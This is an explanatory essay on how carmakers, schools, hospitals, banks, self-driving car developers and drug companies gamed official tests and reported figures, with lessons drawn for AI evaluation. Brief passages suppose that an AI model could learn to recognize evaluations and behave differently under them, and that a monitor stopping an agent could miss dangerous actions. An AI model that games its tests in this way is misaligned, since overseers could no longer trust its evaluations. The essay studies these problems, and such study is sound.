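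Volkswagen went further than tape and hard tires. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognized the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down afterward. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with ICCT, had exposed the difference by measuring cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments. The case concerned nitrogen oxides rather than CO2. The software was also illegal, whereas the rules allowed much of European carmakers' preparation for the fuel test.

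### The repairs

The EU introduced a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in September 2017 for new types of car and a year later for nearly all new cars. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that ICCT expected the new test to roughly halve the gap but warned that it contained new loopholes.

Carmakers soon had a reason to game the new test in the opposite direction, by overstating emissions. Future limits would be percentage cuts from the emissions that the WLTP recorded in 2020, so a higher starting figure would make them easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that some companies had tested cars with a drained battery or with the fuel-saving stop-start system switched off, and were declaring higher emissions than they had measured. The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

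The EU added a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides and fine particles, using portable instruments like those used to expose Volkswagen. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was lenient, at 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Even so, roadside measurements of passing traffic later showed that diesels approved under the road test emitted far less than earlier ones. The EU set no road limit for CO2, but national authorities must check the official CO2 values by testing cars already in use, as the European Commission explains.

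The other major fix was to collect data from cars after they are sold. Since 2021, new cars that burn fuel have had to carry a device that logs fuel use and distance. The latest data from the European Environment Agency cover 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024.

The Commission's first figures showed a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels registered in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used records from many more cars and found a gap, excluding plug-in hybrids, of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. The new cycle has therefore had about the effect ICCT expected, though the gap is slowly growing again.

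Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge, are much worse. Their gap grew from 265% for 2021 registrations to 401% for 2023. The main cause is that the official calculation assumes people drive on electricity more than they do. Suppose a car emits 140 grams per kilometer with its engine running and none on battery power. If the calculation assumes that owners drive electrically for 80% of the distance, the car is rated at 28 grams. If they actually drive electrically for 30% of the distance, it emits 98 grams. Better laboratory tests would not reveal this error.

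The gap has since widened. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road and 24 in the official figures, compared with 138 and 28 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, reports that the carmakers' association wants the correction canceled.

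These errors matter because the legal limits still depend entirely on official figures. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from cars that burn fuel, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their real emissions fell by 1%. By the end of 2026, the Commission must assess whether it can use the on-board data to adjust each carmaker's results from 2030.

### Why the outcomes differed

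The crash test closely resembles the harm it is meant to prevent. A stronger cabin protects a dummy and a driver in much the same way, so the cheapest way to do well is usually to build a stronger cabin. In the fuel test, a carmaker could get a better figure by altering the tires, mirrors or tape on the test car without changing the cars it sold. Carmakers could also do well on the small overlap crash test without strengthening the passenger side, because the barrier struck only the driver's side and the passenger seat held no dummy.

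The testers also had different interests. IIHS is funded by insurers, who pay less when fewer people are hurt. It buys most of the cars it crashes from dealers, although it accepts manufacturers' data for some tests. The European laboratories worked for the carmakers, and the national authorities that should have supervised them were often in countries with large car industries. Reynaert cites a European Parliament evaluation that blamed those countries for failing to detect and stop the gaming.

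Researchers could check crash ratings against death records from the start. Until 2021, they had to rely on volunteers and fuel cards for data on real fuel use, so carmakers could dispute how typical those drivers were. For plug-in hybrids, the gap between test and road results widened even while on-board devices were measuring it. Measurement alone was not enough because worse road results did not count against the manufacturer.

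IIHS took about five years to extend its test to the passenger side. The EU took ten years from announcing its limit to introducing a new laboratory cycle, and the old cycle had already been in use for about a decade when the limit was announced. Part of the difference comes from the tests' legal status. IIHS is a private group and can change its ratings when it likes, but EU legislators have to negotiate, and companies that have invested to meet a limit can fairly ask for notice. The fines probably also made gaming the EU test more tempting than a lost award would have. The two tests differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

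The closest AI equivalent of a crash test is probably a safeguard evaluation in which independent testers attack the released product as a real attacker would. A fixed list of questions that the provider runs on a version it has prepared is more like the old fuel test. But AI testing differs from car testing in several ways. An attacker looks for a safeguard's weak point, whereas a car hits a tree on its weak side only by chance. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognized the test, while an AI model can learn to recognize one without anyone intending it. The largest difference is in the record of harm. Thousands of people die in car crashes every year and every car burns fuel, so researchers can soon tell whether a test is misleading. The catastrophes that AI regulators worry about most are rare or have never happened, so even good monitoring after release could not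 supply a comparable record.

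## What happened when schools, hospitals and restaurants were publicly rated?

Researchers can track outcomes at schools, hospitals and restaurants through exam results, deaths and cases of food poisoning. AI still lacks comparable records. Some governments have also published ratings or set targets while their neighbors did not, so researchers can compare them. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the place that introduced ratings and subtracts the change over the same years in a similar place that did not. If test scores rose by 5 points in a district with ratings and by 3 points next door, researchers would attribute 2 points to the ratings. This estimate is right only if the two districts would have changed by the same amount without the ratings.

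### Where students and patients did better

From 1992 to 2001, England and Wales both published annual performance tables for secondary schools, which newspapers turned into league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government announced it would stop, while England carried on. Students in both countries kept taking the same exams, GCSEs, at about age 16. In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth compared the two countries' results before and after the change.

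Welsh results fell relative to England's by almost two GCSE grades per student per year, according to the University of Bristol's *Naming and shaming schools works*. That is equivalent to the average student getting a C instead of a B in two subjects. The lowest-performing three-quarters of schools accounted for the decline, and the top quarter showed no effect, so publication had mainly helped students at the lower-performing schools.

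The study measured outcomes using GCSE results, which also determined the rankings. The English tables highlighted the share of students with at least five good passes, and some English schools entered students for vocational courses that the tables counted as several GCSEs. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which exams students took. Welsh education policy also diverged from England's in other ways after 2001.

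*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009), a study of American schools, uses a better measure of learning, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The federal government gives this test to a sample of students. Schools face no consequences for bad results, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required states to test students in reading and math every year from third to eighth grade, publish the share who were proficient, and act against schools that repeatedly missed their targets. Some states already had a similar system, so the law changed less there, and the study used those states as the comparison group.

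By 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' average math score by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade math scores also improved somewhat, particularly among low achievers, but reading scores did not improve in either grade. The same researchers report in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Jacob and Dee, 2010) that school districts also spent significantly more in response to the law, so money may explain some of the gain. Test preparation probably doesn't explain it, though, because the gain appeared on a test that schools had no reason to prepare for.

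English hospitals faced harsher pressure. In 2000, patients of the National Health Service (NHS) could wait up to 18 months for a planned operation. The government cut the maximum by three months each year from 2002 to 2005, when it reached 6 months, and then to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a British health economics institute. It also published hospitals' results, and managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Scotland had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the system.

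*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England and Scotland after 2001. The share of people on waiting lists who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months fell in England relative to Scotland. Published and unpublished figures both show this reduction, though they differ on its size.

Targets were not the only cause of the shorter waits of the 2000s. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* also links them to an increase in the supply of care. But Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, points to good evidence that England's four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments substantially reduced deaths. The target was for waiting times, so hospitals could not have reduced deaths by meeting it only on paper.

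### Attention for those near the pass mark

An average can rise while some people gain nothing. Under No Child Left Behind, schools were judged by the share of students who reached a proficiency standard, so a school got no credit for helping a very weak student improve if that student still fell short of the standard.

Suppose the pass mark is 60, luck on the day varies scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and extra tutoring raises a student's expected score by 3. Tutoring increases the chance of passing from 50% to 73% for a student expected to score 60, but by less than one percentage point for students expected to score 45 or 75. A school that wants more passes will tutor the first student, even if the other two would learn just as much.

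*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that when tests in Chicago began to carry consequences for schools, reading and math scores rose noticeably for students in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. This happened under both No Child Left Behind and a similar reform that the city had introduced in 1996. The evidence of gains among the strongest students was mixed. For each reform, the study compared students who took a test after it began to carry consequences with earlier students who had similar past scores but took the same test when little depended on it.

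Because test scores alone do not show what teachers did differently, Neal and Schanzenbach drew on interviews and press reports. One teacher described being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", then to cross off those who would pass anyway, and to concentrate on the rest. The researchers also compared grades and years with stricter and looser standards, and concluded that the level of the standard influences which students get teachers' time. A lower pass mark would direct more help to weaker students, but it would not remove the incentive to neglect students far above or below it.

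### Choosing healthier patients

Hospitals can also improve their figures by changing whom they treat. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery that showed how many patients died, by hospital and by surgeon.

Suppose a hospital sees 100 heart patients. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and ten have a 20% risk. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If it turns away the ten sickest patients, its published death rate falls to 2%. But if those ten have a 30% risk of dying without the operation, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 4.8.

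Both states adjusted their death rates for how ill the patients were, which should remove most of the advantage of turning away very sick patients. But surgeons notice warning signs that aren't in the data. A surgeon who fears the effect of one unlucky death on their rate may also decline a very sick patient, even if the adjustment is fair on average.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore followed patients who might have needed heart surgery, including those who never had it, instead of relying on the death rate among surgical patients. This meant that a hospital could not improve its result in the study by refusing to operate. The study used national records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

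After the report cards appeared, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and used less effective treatments that the cards did not cover, according to a summary of the study by Dranove and colleagues. The cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, care became more expensive and health outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest patients.

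The study's conclusion is limited to the short run, because weak surgeons might later improve or stop operating, and states might learn to adjust better for risk. The study also covers mainly older patients. It is still a serious warning about report cards, because a reader who saw only the surgical death rates could have concluded that the policy was working.

English waiting-time targets led to a milder version of the same problem. University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* describes how hospitals concentrated each year on the patients whose long waits would break that year's target or the next year's. This disadvantaged people who had waited much less time. Other measured aspects of care did not appear to decline, but that is only weak evidence about the aspects nobody measured.

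One eye hospital had a target for how soon new patients got their first appointment but none for follow-up visits. According to evidence discussed in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), it met the target partly by canceling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital may have done this without misreporting any appointments. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this shift toward measured work.

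### Better figures without better results

Some teachers cheated. Under Chicago's 1996 reform, a school with very low scores could go on probation, and a student could have to repeat a grade. In California, some teachers could earn up to $25,000 extra if their school's scores rose enough, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had altered students' answer sheets. They searched for classes whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, and whose answers also formed strange patterns, such as many students giving the same string of answers or missing easy questions while getting hard ones right. They looked for both signs together because either one alone can have an innocent explanation.

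Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. The true rate was probably higher, since their method would miss a teacher who gave students extra time. Even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often people cheated.

The school district let Jacob and Levitt test their method in spring 2002 by giving more than 100 classrooms a second, closely monitored test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged. Classrooms chosen at random kept their gains, as did those with large gains but no suspicious answers. The retest therefore protected good teachers as well as exposing bad ones, because a sudden improvement alone was poor evidence of cheating.

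A score can also mislead when nobody breaks a rule. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test and rewarded or penalized schools according to their progress. Scores rose quickly. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), checked whether Kentucky's students had also improved on other tests, including NAEP. The changes below are in standard deviations.

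| Subject and period | State test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–1994 | +0.76 | −0.03 |
| Fourth-grade math, 1992–1996 | +0.61 | +0.17 |
| Eighth-grade math, 1992–1996 | +0.52 | +0.13 |

The two tests did not cover exactly the same material, so good teaching in Kentucky might have raised state scores more than NAEP scores, but that is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.76 in reading on one test and none on the other. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

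In England, ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should fall smoothly as response times pass eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show that some services instead had a spike just below eight minutes and a sudden drop just above it. Crews could hardly have timed their arrivals so precisely, even if they hurried to beat the limit. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed greatly in the share of calls they classed as most urgent, so they had some control over which calls counted toward the target.

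Emergency departments found ways around the four-hour limit. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time. Official figures for 2004–2005 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported this. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain a 19-point gap. The same target also seems to have reduced deaths, so care can improve even when some departments game the measure.

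That combination makes a good result difficult to interpret, because the same reported figure can have different explanations. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood list four possibilities when an organization reports that it has met its targets. The organization may be doing well at everything, or it may be doing well at what officials measure and badly at the rest. It may also have met the letter of the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact.

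### Did restaurant grades prevent illness?

For years the most encouraging evidence came from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result in the window. From January 1998, a score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors took off 3 points for signs of cockroaches, for example, and 5 for food at the wrong temperature.

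In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that mandatory display of hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more revenue, those with a B 0.7% more and those with a C about 1% less.

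The scores were not entirely trustworthy. Their distribution was smooth before the cards, but afterward many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that owners were stopping at 90 because they had no reason to aim higher. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, so the problem may have grown.

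Hospital records seemed to confirm that restaurant hygiene had improved, because lenient grading by inspectors would not reduce illness. In 1998, admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses rose by 2.9% in Los Angeles. Using both comparisons, Jin and Leslie estimated that the grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that researchers could identify.

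Nobody rechecked the finding for about 15 years. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader began to doubt it while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades near Seattle, when they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they extended the California hospital data from five years to 26 and added decades of laboratory-confirmed cases.

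The longer record revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state, peaked around 1994, and seems to have come mainly from contaminated eggs at one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Infections then fell across southern California, including in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants:

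| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked, and northern California, which they used for comparison, had largely escaped it. They therefore attributed the end of the outbreak to the grade cards. Ho and colleagues confirmed this by applying the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998. The method estimated that these imaginary cards had cut admissions by about 24%, close to its estimate of 27% for the real cards in Los Angeles using the same data.

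The statistical formula also had an error. It allowed foodborne and other digestive illnesses to follow different trends in Los Angeles, but required them to follow the same trend everywhere else. The error is easiest to see when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of southern California. In log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size, foodborne admissions fell by 19 in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 in Los Angeles and 9 elsewhere in the south. The correct estimate of the cards' effect is therefore about zero. The original formula replaced the southern counties' −19 and +9 with their average, −5. As a result, foodborne illness seemed to fall much more in Los Angeles than in its neighbors, and other illness seemed to rise much more, which together produced an apparent effect of −28.

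Jin and Leslie's (2019) reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, partly defended the original conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. Jin and Leslie accepted that there was no significant difference from the rest of southern California, but suggested that the cards might have had benefits outside the county.

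Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such benefits should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors visited the county's more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year. But the drop was equally large across the whole region from the first months of 1998, and it continued a decline that had begun in 1994. When they added just 1993 and 1994 to the data, the apparent effect of the cards was no longer significant, even in comparison with the rest of California. The outbreak explains the drop much better than the cards do.

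Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But the fall in illness was the strongest evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, rather than inspectors more lenient. Without it, it is unclear how much of the 4.4-point rise came from cleaner kitchens. The cards may still have prevented some illness, since the data are too noisy to rule out a modest benefit. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports a more favorable study of New York, where 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. Salmonella rates are more convincing evidence than A grades, but an outbreak can easily distort them, as happened in Los Angeles.

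### What carries over to AI

Researchers will have trouble repeating these studies on AI providers. There are only a few leading companies, and the same laws apply to most of them at about the same time, so there is no comparison group like Scotland or Orange County. Unlike schools and hospitals, providers often choose their own tests, so they can avoid a difficult one as a surgeon might avoid a difficult patient. Chicago's teachers could alter the answers but not choose the exam. The tendency to aim for a pass mark should carry over most directly, even with so few companies.

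## What happened when regulators relied on figures that firms made or paid for?

Supervisors let large banks calculate the risk of their own loans and trades, which gives the banks more control over their figures than Chicago's teachers had over exam scores. AI providers are in a similar position because they run most of their own evaluations.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Shareholders usually regard it as expensive. The Basel Committee, in which supervisors from the main financial centers agree on common rules, at first required capital equal to 8% of nearly every loan to a company. A bank therefore needed as much capital to lend to a safer firm as to a riskier one, but it earned more interest from the riskier firm.

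The Basel II accord of 2004 tried to fix this by letting banks use internal models, subject to their supervisor's approval. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into required capital. For a typical company loan of €1 million, the bank needs about €74,000 of capital if its estimate is 1% and about €56,000 if its estimate is 0.5%, so halving the estimate cuts the required capital by about a quarter, even if the borrower is no safer.

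German supervisors approved banks' risk models one portfolio at a time, so a bank could have some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones in the same year. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compared the two groups using records of individual loans. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain did so more. In a working-paper version, the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones, a large error when the estimate for a typical borrower is only one or two percent.

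Even a model built in good faith on data from calm years would have underestimated defaults during the financial crisis. But loans that banks made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than their other loans, even though the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so their loan officers seem to have recognized a risk that the regulatory models understated.

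In a brief on the study, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. The evidence supports their criticism of the models better than it supports a return to the flat 8%, which had given banks a different reason to take risks.

### Low estimates when capital was scarce

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading with a measure called value-at-risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. According to Begley and colleagues, VaR depends on the bank's assumptions, including how much prices move, how closely they move together and which period of past data is relevant. A bank can lower its VaR by changing any of these assumptions, without selling any risky assets.

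Under rules that the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, required capital was roughly the bank's VaR multiplied by a number k. To discourage low estimates, supervisors raised k if the bank had too many "exceptions", days on which it lost more than its reported VaR. k was 3 for up to four exceptions in 250 trading days, 3.4 for five, and a maximum of 4 for ten or more.

Suppose a bank's true VaR is €100 million and its daily results follow a normal distribution. The table shows what the bank gains by reporting a lower figure.

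| Reported VaR | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Capital before exceptions build up | Capital afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million (accurate) | 2.5 | €300 million | €300 million |
| €80 million | 8 | €240 million | €300 million |
| €70 million | 13 | €210 million | €280 million |
| €60 million | 20 | €180 million | €240 million |

A low estimate saved the bank capital immediately, while the penalty came only as exceptions accumulated. Because the multiplier k was capped at 4, a very low estimate was still profitable after the penalty. The stronger deterrent came at ten exceptions, when supervisors were supposed to presume that the model was faulty and could make the bank replace it.

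A bank short of capital has the most to gain from the delay. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The effect was strongest for banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. A World Economic Forum column on the research, *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), concludes that banks' own risk figures are least informative when accurate ones matter most.

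Exceptions can also rise in a crisis because markets suddenly become more volatile than they were in the model's historical data. To separate this effect from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the jumps in the Basel schedule, where the expected benefit of a low estimate changes abruptly but market conditions do not. Underreporting changed with the benefit, which volatility alone does not easily explain.

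A regulator who checked banks' estimates over ten ordinary years could find them fairly accurate and still receive inaccurate ones in the quarter when accuracy mattered most. Similarly, AI evaluation results could be accurate on average but wrong for a model close to a threshold with serious consequences for its provider.

### A limit on what the models can save

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" for banks' risk-weighted assets, a total in which each asset counts in proportion to its risk. A bank that uses internal models must report a total of at least 72.5% of what the committee's standard formulas would give.

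If the standard formulas give €100 billion, the floor is €72.5 billion, and a bank gains nothing by lowering its model's result below that. But a bank whose honest result would be €90 billion can still hold less capital by reporting €75 billion. A bank whose assets are safe enough to justify €60 billion must also hold capital as if the figure were €72.5 billion. The floor limits how far a bad model can reduce a bank's capital requirement, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

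Governments have introduced the floor slowly. In the EU, it began at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with some allowances lasting longer. British rules are due to start in January 2027. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already prevents large banks from using models to go below the requirement set by the standard formulas. American agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

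### California's count of disengagements

Supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with its later losses, but California asked developers of self-driving cars for a figure that was much harder to check. From 2014, any company testing on the state's public roads with a human driver on board had to report its disengagements, which are times when the car stopped driving itself and the human took over. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

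In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with one every 13,219. A year earlier, Baidu had reported about one every 200 miles. Baidu had driven about 108,000 miles, less than a tenth of Waymo's distance, and had only six disengagements, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000.

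A company could also improve its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads. Suppose its cars disengage once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it reports 55 disengagements, or about one every 1,800 miles. If it instead drives 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 in the suburbs, it reports 19, or about one every 5,300 miles. The average distance between disengagements nearly triples without any change in how the cars drive.

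Test drivers could change the count too. A careful driver takes over at the first sign of trouble, which adds a disengagement and may prevent a crash. A company that wanted a better figure could tell its drivers to wait longer, which could make testing more dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the counts gave no meaningful signal of whether a car was ready for commercial use. Cruise had an interest in the question, but its own rate was among the best that year.

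The DMV eventually agreed and dropped disengagement reporting in new regulations, which took effect on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that kept the car from driving reliably.

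The new definition removes the penalty for cautious drivers, but it leaves more to companies' interpretation. If a car in working order misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver takes over, the company may conclude that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV adopted the definition after stakeholders asked for it as a less burdensome replacement.

The other new requirements depend less on a company's opinion. Companies must report hard braking and when a car gets stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, they must also report more about collisions and the miles they drive, and the DMV can respond to a safety problem by limiting a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it drives. The rules are too recent to show whether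 the new figures are better.

AI providers could soon publish similar counts, such as how often a monitoring system stopped an agent from doing something dangerous. A fall in that number could mean the agents behave better, customers give them easier work, or the monitor misses more dangerous actions.

### Drug trials that journals never published

California received and published every company's count, but drug companies could for decades decide which of their trials doctors would read about. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It did not have to publish them in medical journals, where most doctors looked for evidence.

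In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, published *Effectiveness of antidepressants* with several colleagues. The paper compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to the journal articles about the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the outcome the trial was designed to measure. All but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

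The drugs also looked more effective than they were. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the estimated benefit was between 10% and 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, depending on the drug. The antidepressants still outperformed placebos on average, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, later repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals accurately reported all the positive trials and 7 of the negative ones. For the older drugs, they had accurately reported only about one in ten negative trials. Published results also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by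 half as much, 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. Its maker had run seven trials, but only the two that succeeded appeared in journals. An industry's average can therefore improve while one company's published record remains misleading.

### What registration and reporting laws changed

One explanation for the improvement is trial registration. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. A company that registered a trial could no longer hide that it had taken place, or easily change which outcome counted as the main one.

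The table of trials in the 2022 study fits this explanation. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in a journal in some form, although two were reported misleadingly. None of the six unpublished trials had one. Registration may not explain the difference, because unregistered trials were probably older on average and five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a sharper change among 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register the trial and name its main outcome in advance.

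Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers had more freedom to emphasize whichever outcome turned out well. But standard heart disease care also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the study can't be used to determine how much.

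US law went further in 2007 by requiring sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, followed 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% in total by the time of the study. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

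Companies complied more often than universities and other nonindustrial sponsors, perhaps because they had legal departments and other business before the FDA. For AI, it is more useful to compare two duties on the same companies. Drug makers reported their failed trials to the FDA because they could not sell the drug otherwise, but they were much less reliable about informing the public when sales did not depend on it.

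Finding out whether AI system cards are selective would require a comparison like Turner's, between the cards and the Model Reports held by the EU's AI Office. The FDA publishes the reviews Turner used, but the AI Office does not publish Model Reports, so outsiders cannot yet make the comparison for AI.

### Credit ratings with legal force

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest down to the grades that investors call junk. The agencies originally sold these ratings to investors, but since the early 1970s the bond's issuer has usually paid for them.

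By then American regulators had begun to use ratings in their rules. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, and it recognized only a few agencies for this. A good rating therefore became valuable even to an investor who did not believe it. Under a 2001 rule, for example, a bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of an AAA security made from such loans. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy called such ratings "regulatory licenses".

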